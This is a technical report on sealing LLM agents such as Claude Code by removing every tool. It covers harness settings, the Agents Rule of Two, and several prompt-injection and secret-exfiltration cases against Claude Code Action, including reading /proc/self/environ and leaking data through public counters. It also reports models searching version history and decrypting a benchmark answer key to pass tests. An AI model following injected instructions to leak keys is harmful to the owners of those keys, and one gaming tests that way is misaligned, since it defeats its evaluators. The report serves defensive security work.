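# Running an LLM agent with every tool removed: what a deny-all configuration stops and what it leaves open

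## What tools give an LLM agent, and what is left without them

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task using software tools, such as functions that open files or fetch web pages. The model takes in text and produces text. A second program, called the harness, builds the model's prompt, offers it tools, runs the calls it makes and handles its output. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two harnesses for programmers.

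The operator of a harness can usually restrict its tools, and some harnesses let the operator remove all of them. The model can then only read its prompt and write an answer. Operators do this mainly to let a model read text from strangers without giving those strangers a way to act through it, or to find out what the model can do from its prompt alone. Both reasons can apply when the maintainer of a software project asks a model to summarise a bug report from someone she does not know.

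### The agent loop

Agents of this kind run in a loop. The account that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives of OpenAI's harness fits most others too. For the bug report it would go like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the maintainer's request and the report itself.
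2. The model generates a response. This is either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, for example a request to read the source file that the stranger blames for the crash.
3. If the response is a request, the harness carries it out and collects the result, here the contents of the file.
4. The harness appends the request and the result to the context and sends the whole of it to the model again.
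5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a response without a tool call, which the harness shows to the maintainer as the summary.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own." It receives only a description of the inputs a tool accepts and, later, the result, not the tool's code. To delete a file, for example, the model must emit a request in the agreed format, and another program must act on it. Writing "I have deleted the file" in an ordinary sentence does not delete the file.

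That other program doesn't have to run on the maintainer's computer. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and one kind of code execution on its own servers, and a single request from a harness can trigger several searches before any response comes back. Blocking outside websites on the local machine doesn't stop these tools. To remove them, the harness has to leave them out of its request.

### Shell, file, web and sub-agent tools

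Claude Code has one tool for reading files, two for searching them (Glob matches file names, Grep matches contents) and one for editing them, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. A model could use these to check the stranger's claim against the source code and write a fix. File tools send nothing over the network themselves, but write access can let data out indirectly. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that some files, such as a shell's start-up file, run automatically, and that other configuration files hold addresses an attacker could change to redirect data.

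Web tools bring in pages, nearly all of them written by somebody else. According to Anthropic's security notes, Claude Code's fetching tool usually passes the page to a separate model call, and the main model gets that call's answer instead of the raw page. Fetching a page can also send data out, because the model can put any text in the request's address, and whoever runs the server can read it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, counts every tool that can make a web request as a possible way to send out stolen data, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. A browser tool that fills in forms can also change records on other people's servers.

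A sub-agent tool starts a second model session with its own context and its own list of tools. Our model might use one to search old reports for duplicates while it reads a new report. What the first model can read, change and send through this tool depends entirely on what the second session has.

A shell runs commands, so it can do most of what the tools above do. Standard commands read, search and write files, and download from or upload to any web address. Bolin's listing describes the Codex shell tool as one for "spawning new processes locally", which can include another command-line agent. A search service that runs on the provider's servers, or a tool from an MCP server (an outside program that supplies extra tools through the Model Context Protocol), may have no command-line equivalent. But an operator who removes the file, web and sub-agent tools and leaves the shell has taken away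 very little. Anthropic's permissions documentation for Claude Code warns that a model with a shell can still reach any web address through ordinary download programs.

Forbidding particular shell commands gives weak protection. A Claude Code rule against a command matches the command's text, so the same program can get through if it is started with a differently written command. Anthropic tells users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary. More generally, NVIDIA notes that a harness can inspect a call before running it but cannot see or control what a separate process does once the call has started it, and that the process normally runs with all the user's permissions.

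### The deny-all configuration

A deny-all configuration is a set of harness settings that gives the model no tools. It excludes shell, file, web and sub-agent tools, tools from MCP servers, and tools that the provider runs on its side. The tool list must also stay empty throughout the conversation, because an MCP server can change the tools it offers mid-conversation, as Bolin notes.

The harness has to enforce a deny-all configuration; telling the model to use no tools is not enough. Anthropic distinguishes permission rules, which Claude Code applies whatever the model does, from instructions in the prompt, which only influence what the model tries. A harness can make a tool absent by never describing it to the model, or describe the tool but reject calls to it, in which case the tool is refused. Claude Code can do either, and one of its settings removes the descriptions of all tools at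 once.

In this report, a sealed agent is a model under a deny-all configuration. Its only input is its prompt, and its only action is to write text. No standard defines the term. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses "Sealed VM" differently, for the virtual machine in its desktop product Claude Cowork, where the agent still runs code and edits the user's files.

An agent without tools is enough for the maintainer's request. Anthropic lists summarisation among the tasks that need no tool, along with translation and general-knowledge questions. But the model cannot open the source file to check whether the stranger is right, search for an earlier report of the same crash, or label this one.

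Even with no tools, an operator needs to check what enters the prompt and what happens to the answer. The prompt may contain more than the maintainer typed, because harnesses add material. Codex, for example, inserts the name of the working directory, the type of shell and any standing instructions the user has saved. If a script scans the summary for the word "critical" and wakes an engineer when it finds it, the model's text has an effect in the world even though no tool is listed. Anthropic advises developers who extract decisions from prose this way to turn them into tool calls, which would at least make them visible in the settings. An operator who wants an agent whose output has no outside effects has to look for such scripts in the surrounding code.

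Sealing an agent also makes it possible to run tests whose answers it could otherwise look up. Anthropic reports that Claude models have looked through a project's version history to find the answers to a coding test, and that one model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. If the maintainer wanted to know whether a model can diagnose a crash from the report alone, giving it a shell would spoil the test, since the project's history may contain the fix. A sealed agent cannot look up the fix, but it may still remember it from training if the project is public and the bug is old, so a correct diagnosis does not prove that it reasoned its way there.

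### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Security is the more common reason for taking tools away. All current language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Willison, a software developer, coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes commands disguised as data. The maintainer's request and the stranger's report reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by source. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, where the user is normally the victim, from jailbreaking, where the user tries to talk a model out of its rules.

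The bug report might describe a crash and then include an instruction for the assistant to find the project's access keys and post them in a reply. Microsoft's threat researchers observed injection attempts in public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, where several vendors' agents process issues that anyone can file. In one attempt, the instruction was in text that a browser does not display, so a maintainer reading the page would have seen an ordinary report, while the model also received the hidden text.

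Posting the keys would be exfiltration, the movement of a secret to someone who should not have it. Exfiltration requires a way to read the secret and a way to send it. Claude Code had both in an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting it with a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but also asked for the contents of a cloud credentials file to be sent to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. This rate is weak evidence of how Claude would respond to strangers' bug reports, because here the instruction came from the user and the model had less reason to be suspicious. The remedy, however, applies to both cases. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request and by keeping the file out of reach.

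Defences that depend on the model learning to ignore such instructions have a poor record, though it has improved. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking (summarised in Willison (2025), *New prompt injection papers*). Attacks adapted to each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero. More recently, Anthropic put the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, at about 0.1% for single attempts and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive ones. The two results come from different tests and are not directly comparable. The rate after 100 attempts still matters because a stranger can file a hundred bug reports.

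Asking a person to approve each action has a different weakness. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them.

Removing tools applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the rights its task requires. Summarising a bug report requires none. Least privilege is one of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out for computer systems in 1975, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying those principles to agents. An injected instruction still reaches an agent without tools, and the agent may well try to follow it, but it cannot open a file of keys or post a reply. The lack of tools should also protect a key that the harness holds in an environment variable (a named string that a process inherits from the process that started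 it), provided the harness does not copy the key into the prompt. Some designs use a model without tools to read untrusted text for a second model that keeps its tools.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a rule for designers. It builds on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser and on Willison's "lethal trifecta", his name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta holds, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

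- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta asks at a minimum for human approval or some other reliable check.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the assistant reads strangers' mail (A), can see the inbox (B) and can send mail (C). Its designers can block the attack by removing any one of these. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it never sees the instructions. Without B, it runs in a test environment with nothing worth stealing. Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

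A deny-all configuration leaves A in place, because the task is to read the stranger's report. It removes C, at least for the model's own actions. It removes only part of B. The model can no longer fetch anything private, but it can still use whatever the prompt contains, so a maintainer who pastes a confidential server log next to the report restores B. The agent then has A and B, which the rule permits, and the protection depends entirely on the absence of C.

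Microsoft restates the rule for agents in GitHub workflows, but it describes B as access to secrets "via tools" and C as outside communication via tools. A deny-all configuration then removes both by definition, and the pasted log no longer counts toward B. Meta's broader version of B is better for checking an agent with no tools.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without reading a secret. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The dispute does not affect a sealed agent, because it lacks C.

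Meta names misinformation in the agent's response as one effect of an injection that the rule does not prevent. The stranger's text can still distort the summary, for example by making the model report that the bug is already fixed or that a certain command will fix it. The maintainer has a shell, her keys and a network connection, so if she believes the summary and runs the command, it can use all the abilities that the configuration took from the model.

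## Claude Code's settings for a session without tools

In Claude Code, the switch `--disallowedTools "*"` removes nearly every tool. Several other switches appear to do the same but leave the model able to read files or run commands. Even with every tool gone, the harness can still add text to the prompt and run programs without a request from the model, so sealing off the agent requires a few more settings.

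The settings change quickly. Anthropic's command-line reference is undated, but the newest release it mentions is 2.1.328. *Claude Code v2.1.248 Major Updates* (2026), a release summary from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, counted 49 changes in release 2.1.248. It appeared on 28 August, one day after the company's summary for 2.1.247. At that pace, the reference describes the program as it stood in autumn 2026.

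### Removing built-in and MCP tools

The `--tools` flag sets which built-in tools a session has, and an empty string, `--tools ""`, leaves none. The flag doesn't affect MCP tools. If the maintainer has connected an MCP server that edits issues on her code-hosting site, `--tools ""` removes the shell and file tools, but the model can still edit issues. Anthropic tells users to remove MCP tools by adding `--disallowedTools "mcp__*"`, which matches the name of every MCP tool.

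`--disallowedTools` sets deny rules. The bare name `Bash`, Claude Code's name for its shell tool, removes the tool's description from the context. A scoped rule such as `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell available and blocks only commands that begin with `rm`, the Unix delete command. `Bash(*)` has the same effect as `Bash`, according to Anthropic's permissions documentation. An asterisk alone matches every tool name, including those of MCP tools.

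Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. If a session starts by denying `"*"`, a project's settings cannot restore shell access. According to Anthropic's permissions guide for the Agent SDK, the version of Claude Code for use inside other programs, deny rules also apply in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips nearly all requests for approval.

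EndConversation is a partial exception. This tool only lets the model end a session, as a last resort against sustained abuse. No deny rule removes it while any other tool remains. Anthropic exempted it because the safeguard only works if the session cannot switch it off. `--disallowedTools "*"` removes every tool, including EndConversation, unless an allow rule names it. `--tools ""` removes it only if the session has no MCP tools. If a maintainer denies every other tool by name, EndConversation will remain, which is harmless but confusing if she expected an empty list.

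Denying tools one at a time can also add new ones. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code normally leaves out its two search tools, Glob and Grep, because the model can search using the shell. If the maintainer denies Bash, both come back. She may have meant to keep the model away from her files, but it now has two dedicated tools for searching them, in addition to the file reader it already had. By default, Glob also lists files that the project's version control ignores, where programmers often keep local passwords. Grep skips ignored files in a general search but will search one if the model supplies its path.

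On Windows, by contrast, denying Bash normally turns off the PowerShell tool too if Git Bash is installed, because the model could otherwise run the forbidden command there. Neither this rule nor the previous one matters to an operator who denies every tool with the asterisk.

### Switches that leave some tools in place

`--allowedTools` lists the tools that run without asking for approval, and tools not on the list stay available. In `bypassPermissions` mode, a session with only Read on the list will still run shell commands and edit files without asking. The switch can also add tools. Naming Glob or Grep restores both on systems that leave them out, and naming one of the task-tracking tools adds that group on newer models, which do not get it by default.

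The `dontAsk` permission mode comes closer to a lockdown, since it denies every call that would otherwise prompt for approval. Anthropic suggests combining it with a short allow list for an agent that runs unattended. But many calls never need approval, including reading files in the working directory, running shell commands that Claude Code recognises as read-only, and starting a sub-agent. With `dontAsk` and no allow list, the model could still open the source file that the stranger blames for the crash, and any key stored next to it.

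`--restricted`, which requires release 2.1.248 or later, is for test programs that drive Claude Code on a shared machine. It removes WebFetch and the built-in tools that run commands or code, unless the operator names them individually in `--tools`. The file tools, including those for editing, remain but work only inside the working directories. Anthropic does not list WebSearch among the tools that the switch removes. Removing Bash brings back Glob and Grep, so a restricted session can search files as well as read them. The switch helps most with a sealed agent by making the session ignore the user's and the project's settings files. The session loads only settings that an organisation manages centrally or that the operator passes on the command line.

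`--bare` starts Claude Code without the hooks, plugins, saved instructions and other material it usually loads from the machine. Anthropic recommends it for scripts and plans to make it the default for non-interactive runs. The model still has its shell, file-reading and file-editing tools, so `--bare` alone does very little to protect the maintainer from instructions in a hostile bug report.

`--safe-mode` also disables customisations, to help users find out which one has broken their set-up, but all the built-in tools keep working. It accepts an ordinary subscription login, while `--bare` needs an API key or a cloud provider's credentials.

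### Absent tools and refused tools

A bare-name deny rule removes a tool from the model's tool list if the rule is in place when the conversation starts. If the rule is added partway through, Claude Code usually leaves the tool on the list and rejects calls to it. According to Anthropic's page on prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the opening part of each request and reuses it on the next turn if the text has not changed. Tool descriptions are in that opening part, so deleting one would mean paying to process the whole conversation again. Claude Code avoids this by leaving the list unchanged when tool search is on. Tool search, the default on supported models, loads some tool descriptions only when the model needs them.

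Removing a tool is usually better than refusing calls to it. It shortens the context and keeps the model from using turns on calls that cannot succeed, which GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* gives as a reason for hiding tools in its own harness, Copilot CLI. Refusal also protects the operator only if the harness rejects every call, and other harnesses have not always done so. In a closed-book test, a model that sees a file reader but gets an error each time it tries to use it may write about the error instead of answering the question.

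One advantage of refusing tools instead of removing them is that attempts leave a record. In streaming output, Claude Code can report each denied call as it happens and list them all at the end. If a stranger's bug report led the model to request the shell during a task that doesn't need it, the maintainer would see the request and could look at the report more closely. If the shell were removed, the model would have nothing to call, and she might not notice anything unless the summary looked odd. An operator who removes the tools can still get some of that warning by reading the answers, or by testing samples of incoming text on a machine that holds nothing of value.

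### What the harness adds or runs by itself

A tool list controls only what the model can request. Claude Code also does a lot before the model's first response, and deny rules do not cover those actions.

| Added or run by the harness | How to turn it off |
|---|---|
| Default system prompt, with details about the user's set-up | `--system-prompt` with replacement text |
| CLAUDE.md files and auto memory | `--bare` or `--safe-mode` |
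| Hooks | `--bare`, or `--safe-mode` for all but an organisation's own hooks |
| MCP servers configured on the machine or in the project | `--bare` or `--strict-mcp-config` |
| Skills and custom commands named in the prompt | `--disable-slash-commands` |
| An earlier conversation | Leave out `--continue` and `--resume` |
| Contents of files referred to with an @ sign | Possibly `--bare` |
| Advisor, a second model on Anthropic's servers | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADVISOR_TOOL=1` |

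The default system prompt includes details that vary from user to user, such as where Claude Code keeps its memory files. The `--exclude-dynamic-system-prompt-sections` switch moves these details into the first user message, where the model still reads them, rather than deleting them. Replacing the whole system prompt is more thorough, but it doesn't remove CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that programmers write for a project or for themselves. That file is in a separate part of the context and needs its own switch to exclude it. According to Anthropic's glossary, auto memory is the counterpart that the model writes. Either could invalidate a closed-book test, because it may contain the answer.

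Hooks pose a more serious risk. Anthropic defines them as shell commands, web requests, MCP tool calls, prompts or sub-agents that run automatically at set points in a session. If a hook runs a command at the start of a session, Claude Code adds any text the command prints to the model's context. In non-interactive mode (`-p`), Claude Code runs a project's hooks and connects to its MCP servers without showing a warning dialog, even in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. If the stranger sent a proposed fix with the bug report, and the maintainer downloaded it and started such a session in that folder, hooks in the stranger's copy of the project would run on her machine even if she had removed all the model's tools.

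A project can also start programs without hooks. Datadog Security Labs found that a project could change the list of folders where the computer looks for programs. When Claude Code then tried to run Git, the version-control program, for its routine checks, it ran a file from the project instead. The user had trusted the folder in these tests, but the file ran before the first prompt and without any response from the model. The simplest precaution is to start the session in an empty folder.

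Skills are stored instructions that a user can call up by typing a slash and a name. Claude Code expands the name before the model sees the prompt, and a skill can contain commands for the harness to run in a shell. A script that builds prompts from other people's text could therefore trigger those commands even if the model has no tools. Denying an MCP server's tools keeps them from the model, but the server itself is a program that still starts unless it is left out of the configuration.

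Resuming a conversation restores everything in it, including the contents of files that the model read when it still had tools. By default, the conversation also keeps its original system prompt. Resuming the maintainer's sealed session later with her usual tools is also a risk, because the model would then have both those tools and the stranger's text. `--no-session-persistence` prevents this by not saving the session.

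File references are the least certain item in the table. When a user writes an @ sign followed by a path, the harness adds that file's contents to the conversation, or a listing if the path is a folder, according to PromptLayer's *Claude Code @-mention*. The model receives this text without calling a tool. Simplified mode, which `--bare` switches on, disables attachments, according to an unofficial list of settings by brewpirate. An operator might rely on that switch to keep a stranger's text from pulling in a private file, but this evidence for it is thin, and the maintainer would do better to test it on her own version.

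The advisor is an experimental provider-side tool that lets the model consult a second, usually stronger model during a task. It receives the whole conversation and returns advice. Anthropic says the advisor has no name that a permission rule can refer to, so `--disallowedTools "*"` may not remove it. A session has an advisor only if somebody has chosen one, but Claude Code saves the choice, and the user may have forgotten making it. The environment variable in the table disables the feature completely. As far as the documentation shows, an advisor cannot post the maintainer's keys anywhere, but it would spoil a test of what the smaller model can work out alone.

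WebSearch also runs on Anthropic's servers, but it appears in Claude Code as an ordinary named tool, and both `--tools ""` and the asterisk remove it.

### A complete command

The following command combines these settings for the maintainer's bug report. It assumes a macOS or Linux shell, an API key in the environment, and the report saved as `report.txt` in her home folder.

```
cd "$(mktemp -d)"
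CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADVISOR_TOOL=1 claude \
  -p "Summarise the bug report on standard input." \
  --tools "" \
  --disallowedTools "*" \
  --strict-mcp-config \
  --bare \
  --restricted \
  --disable-slash-commands \
  --no-session-persistence \
  --system-prompt "You summarise bug reports for a maintainer." \
  --output-format stream-json --verbose \
  < ~/report.txt
```

The first line creates an empty temporary folder and moves into it, so Claude Code has no project to load anything from. The second disables the advisor and starts Claude Code. `-p` makes the run non-interactive. The maintainer's request should come directly after it, because `--disallowedTools` accepts multiple values and might otherwise treat the request as one of them. The last line supplies the report as standard input, which Claude Code accepts up to 10 MB.

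`--disallowedTools "*"` would be enough by itself to block every tool that has a name, and `--tools ""` is there in case somebody later narrows that deny rule. With `--strict-mcp-config`, Claude Code normally loads only the MCP servers listed with `--mcp-config`. This command lists none, so none should load, although an organisation that manages its MCP servers centrally may have its own rules.

`--bare` stops CLAUDE.md, memory, hooks and plugins from loading. It would still load skills from any folder added with `--add-dir`, so the command adds no folder. Anthropic notes that a variable set in a settings file overrides the same variable set in the shell. Without `--restricted`, an old entry in the maintainer's settings could therefore cancel the variable that disables the advisor, and a forgotten allow rule that names EndConversation could also take effect.

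The remaining switches keep slash commands from expanding, prevent the session from being saved and replace the system prompt. The two output options print the session as a stream of events, which the maintainer can use to check it. She can then remove those options to get plain text.

The command needs release 2.1.248 or later because it uses `--restricted`. On an older version it should fail before the run starts, since Claude Code reports an invalid switch as an error. Classmethod mentions an environment variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_RESTRICTED=1`, that has the same effect. The switch is safer, because a program normally ignores an environment variable it does not recognise.

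Someone with a subscription and no API key can replace `--bare` with `--safe-mode`, but hooks set by an organisation's administrators would still run. With `--bare`, the operator usually puts the key in an environment variable, where any program that the harness starts may be able to read it. A helper program can also supply the key if the operator names that program in the settings she passes on the command line.

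### Confirming the tool list

Anthropic describes each of these switches separately, so an operator who combines nine of them should check the result. With streaming output, Claude Code prints a `system/init` event at or near the start. The event names the model and lists the tools, MCP servers and plugins the session has loaded. For this command, all three lists should be empty. The server list is worth checking even when the tool list is empty, because a remote server can still show as pending at that point and connect later.

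Users can also ask the model which tools it has. Anthropic suggests this for a quick look and calls the reply a conversational summary. A model can misdescribe its own tools, so a reply that lists none is much weaker evidence than the event.

The `system/init` event can omit a tool that the model is able to use. When Schmalbach, a software developer, ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 as the main model and Opus 4.6 as its advisor, the event's tool list did not include the advisor. The advisor appeared in the stream only when the model consulted it, as an event of type `server_tool_use`. The maintainer can search the stream for that type, but finding none in a single run is weak evidence that the advisor is off, because the model decides when to consult it.

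The maintainer can test whether a file reference in a bug report pulls in the file's contents. She can save a random word in a file, mention the file with an @ sign in a made-up report, and send the report through the command she normally uses, with a request to repeat the word. If the word comes back, text in a report can pull in files from her machine even with every tool removed. She should then strip such references before reports reach Claude Code, or run it under a user account that can't open anything private. The test report has to be passed in the same way as real reports, because Claude Code may treat the request after `-p` and the text on standard input differently.

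None of these checks stays valid for long, because Claude Code downloads new versions in the background and starts using them at the next launch. An operator who depends on a sealed session can set `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER=1`, which according to Anthropic lets her decide when to upgrade, and repeat the checks after each upgrade.

### Copilot CLI, Codex and a plain API call

GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguishes more explicitly than Claude Code between hiding a tool from the model and refusing its use. `--available-tools` and `--excluded-tools` determine which tools the model knows about, while `--allow-tool` and `--deny-tool` determine which of them it may use. A deny rule overrides any permission, even `--allow-all`. But if an operator gives both an available list and an excluded list, Copilot CLI ignores the excluded list. GitHub gives examples of short tool lists but no setting for an empty one.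 An operator could exclude every tool by name, but the list would miss any tool that a later version adds. Approval prompts are not enough either, because Copilot CLI lets the model read files and run read-only shell commands without asking.

The same distinction between a tool and the program behind it applies in Codex. Datadog Security Labs found that a trusted project's MCP configuration could make Codex start a process chosen by an attacker before the user had typed anything. Taking the server's tools away from the model would not have prevented that. A sealed Codex session therefore needs an empty MCP configuration as well as having its shell and other tools removed.

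A direct call to the model's API needs no deny list. The developer sends a model name, a length limit and the messages, and the model has tools only if the request also lists them. This includes provider-side tools such as the advisor. The sample code in Anthropic's *Advisor tool* adds it to the request's list of tools, and Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes it as "just another entry" there. A request without the list has no advisor, web search or shell. It also has no hooks, skills, memory files or file references, since those are features of the harness. For the maintainer's summary, a short script that sends her request and the report would do everything that the long command above does, and she could read the whole prompt in the script.

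There are still practical reasons to use a harness. A Claude subscription covers Claude Code, whereas calling the API from a script requires a key and is billed per request. Claude Code also retries failed requests, can switch to another model when the first is overloaded, estimates what a run has cost and stops near a spending limit. A team that already uses it for other jobs may prefer adding one more command to maintaining a new program.

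Researchers may have a different reason for removing the tools: to measure how much they contribute. They would run Claude Code twice with the same system prompt and remove the tools in one of the runs. If they compared Claude Code with a bare API call instead, the system prompts would differ as well as the tools, and they couldn't tell which had changed the results.

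## The Claude Code GitHub Action leak: environment variables without a shell

Removing the shell from Claude Code does not by itself protect an API key that the harness holds in an environment variable. In June 2026, Microsoft described how its threat researchers had extracted such a key from Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub workflows. Shell commands in their test could not access the key, but the model could read it with its file-reading tool.

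### How a key gets into the environment and out again

When one program starts another, the new program normally receives a copy of the first one's environment variables. A key that the maintainer sets in her shell's start-up file therefore reaches every program she launches from that shell, including Claude Code, and every program that Claude Code launches. *Secure agent setup*, from the documentation for the agent framework Apache Magpie, gives an Anthropic key, a GitHub token and an Amazon cloud key as examples of what a session inherits this way.

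Claude Code may need `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, which it sends to the API in a request header, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*. With `-p`, it always uses this key if one is set, even if the user is logged in with a subscription. The header is separate from the prompt, so the model does not normally see the key.

A one-line shell command can read every environment variable it inherits and send the values out with an ordinary download program. The shell fills in the values, so a key stored in a variable doesn't have to enter the model's context, and a model that would refuse to repeat a key may never see it. Anthropic describes the variables in its cloud sessions as ones "that any command Claude runs can read" and tells users not to keep credentials there.

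Removing the shell closes this route, which is the most direct one. But the key is still in the harness's own process, and Linux makes a process's environment variables readable through a file, `/proc/self/environ`, which lists the variables of whichever process opens it. A shell command that opens this file gets the shell's variables, while the harness gets its own. The file shows the values the process started with, so deleting a variable later usually doesn't remove it from the file.

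### RyotaK's findings and environment scrubbing

Suppose the maintainer wants Claude to summarise and label every new bug report automatically. She can set up Claude Code Action so that each new issue starts a temporary machine, called a runner, where Claude Code processes the report. Depending on the workflow, the runner may also hold her Anthropic key, a GitHub token for changing the repository, cloud credentials and tokens for publishing packages. The stranger's text and the project's keys are then on the same machine, and Claude acts without anyone approving each step.

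By default, the action checks that whoever triggers it has write access to the repository. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that this check also let through any GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create. RyotaK demonstrated an attack on a workflow that Anthropic used to sort its own issues. The workflow's `--allowedTools` list included only one shell command, which displays labels. But Claude Code runs many read-only commands without approval, and instructions in a hostile issue led the model to use one of them to read environment variables from `/proc/self/environ`. The model then copied them into the issue with a GitHub tool from an MCP server.

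The two most valuable variables let the workflow prove its identity to outside services. An attacker could exchange them for a token that allowed changes to the repository's code. The action's own repository had a similar workflow, so an attacker could have planted code there that would spread to every project using the action.

RyotaK's second finding didn't require a GitHub App, because anyone could trigger Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied. By default, the action also posted a summary of each run on a public page, so a secret that reached the summary became public even if the model had no tool for sending it.

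RyotaK reported the first problem on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. The second took several rounds of fixes between February and April. On 17 February, somebody exploited a similar mistake in the workflow of another coding agent, Cline. Anthropic switched off the public summary by default, restricted a GitHub command that could contact outside addresses, and began removing secrets from the environment of the processes that Claude Code starts.

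Removing secrets in this way is called environment scrubbing. In Claude Code, the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` turns it on. Scrubbing alone leaves a gap on Linux, because a process may be able to read its parent's variables under `/proc`. Novee Security, an automated penetration-testing company, found this weakness in Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code 2.1.98 addressed this. When scrubbing is on, this version isolates subprocesses on Linux, according to Claude World, an unofficial site that tracks Claude Code releases. Another such site, claudekit, dates the release to 9 April 2026 and says the isolation keeps a subprocess from seeing other processes on the machine.

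By June, RyotaK had reported about 50 separate ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run arbitrary commands. The count is RyotaK's own, but it is a good reason to remove the shell rather than rely on rules about which commands may run.

### The Read tool and the fix in version 2.1.128

Microsoft's researchers tested the action in a workflow that users without write access could trigger. Allowing those users turns scrubbing on automatically. Shell commands ran inside Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox, with a scrubbed environment.

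The Read tool had neither protection. The harness runs shell commands in a new process, whose environment variables it can choose, but it opens files itself. The researchers' injected instruction led the model to call Read on `/proc/self/environ`, and the result included the harness's `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`.

Two other safeguards might have stopped the key from leaking at this point. Claude tends to refuse to print credentials, and GitHub hides strings that its scanner recognises as keys. Both failed in this test because neither recognised the key.

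How an attacker could extract the key depended on the workflow. The attacker could have the model send the key in a web request or post it in an issue comment, or could read it in the public log if the workflow printed its full output. In a public repository the workflow file is also public, so an attacker can check in advance which of these methods will work.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic released version 2.1.128, in which Read always rejects certain sensitive files under `/proc`. This blocks the demonstrated route, but Read still runs outside the shell's sandbox. According to Apache Magpie, Read, Edit and Write have all the rights of the user who started Claude Code, and only deny rules keep them away from private files. If the maintainer also keeps a key in an ordinary file, the fix doesn't protect that copy.

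Microsoft's test shows that the route existed, but not how often an attack would have succeeded. The report describes one successful run, and the researchers had tailored their text to this harness. The flaw was also hard to find. An hour of automated searching from outside the program found nothing, and the team discovered the flaw only after giving an AI model the source code and directing its analysis.

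### Novee Security's repeated reports

Elad Meged of Novee also found a series of flaws in Claude Code Action. He told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*) that each fix moved the boundary of what counted as safe, and that "the patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved." He presented the work at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the flaws were in the vendors' own repositories, which ran default configurations.

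The notes that one attendee published as *Elad Meged (Novee Security)* describe three rounds over about three months:

1. The action approved some Git commands in advance, and its checks missed that one of them could start other programs. Meged could therefore read all the workflow's secrets. Anthropic limited the shell to a short list of commands.
2. A read-only command could still open files outside the project folder. Anthropic first classed this as outside its threat model. Meged then used it to read the environment, and the action published the result in its own run summary. Anthropic closed that output.
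3. The model could still read files but no longer had an obvious way to send anything. It did have WebFetch, which could visit about 98 approved sites without asking. Requests to one of them changed a public counter, and Meged used such counters to spell out a secret.

Official vulnerability records confirm the third round. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54316* describes how data could leave through a pre-approved address on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. An `--allowedTools` list did not restrict requests to that address, and the data at risk included files, environment variables and command output. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives 23 June as the publication date and rates the severity at 6.0 out of 10.

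Meged told Help Net Security that none of the fixes was careless and that each closed the specific hole. He attributed the leaks to combinations of decisions that were each reasonable alone. One part of the harness approved a command because it only read a file, and another published the output by default. He recommends checking again when a program uses a result, and tracing where an agent's output goes after each approved step. That work makes sense for a team whose agent needs tools, but the maintainer only wants a summary and can avoid most of it by removing the tools.

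### Why a sealed agent's answer cannot reveal the key

The case for removing every tool can be stated in terms of probability. Let S be the secret, P the complete prompt, R the random numbers that the system uses to choose each word, and Y the model's answer. With fixed weights and no tool results, the answer depends on nothing but the prompt and the random numbers:

Y = f(P, R)

Suppose that P and R together are independent of S, meaning that someone who knew the key could not predict the prompt or the random numbers any better than someone who didn't. For any possible key s and any possible answer y, then:

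```
Pr(Y = y | S = s) = Σ Pr(P = p, R = r | S = s)
                  = Σ Pr(P = p, R = r)
                  = Pr(Y = y)
```

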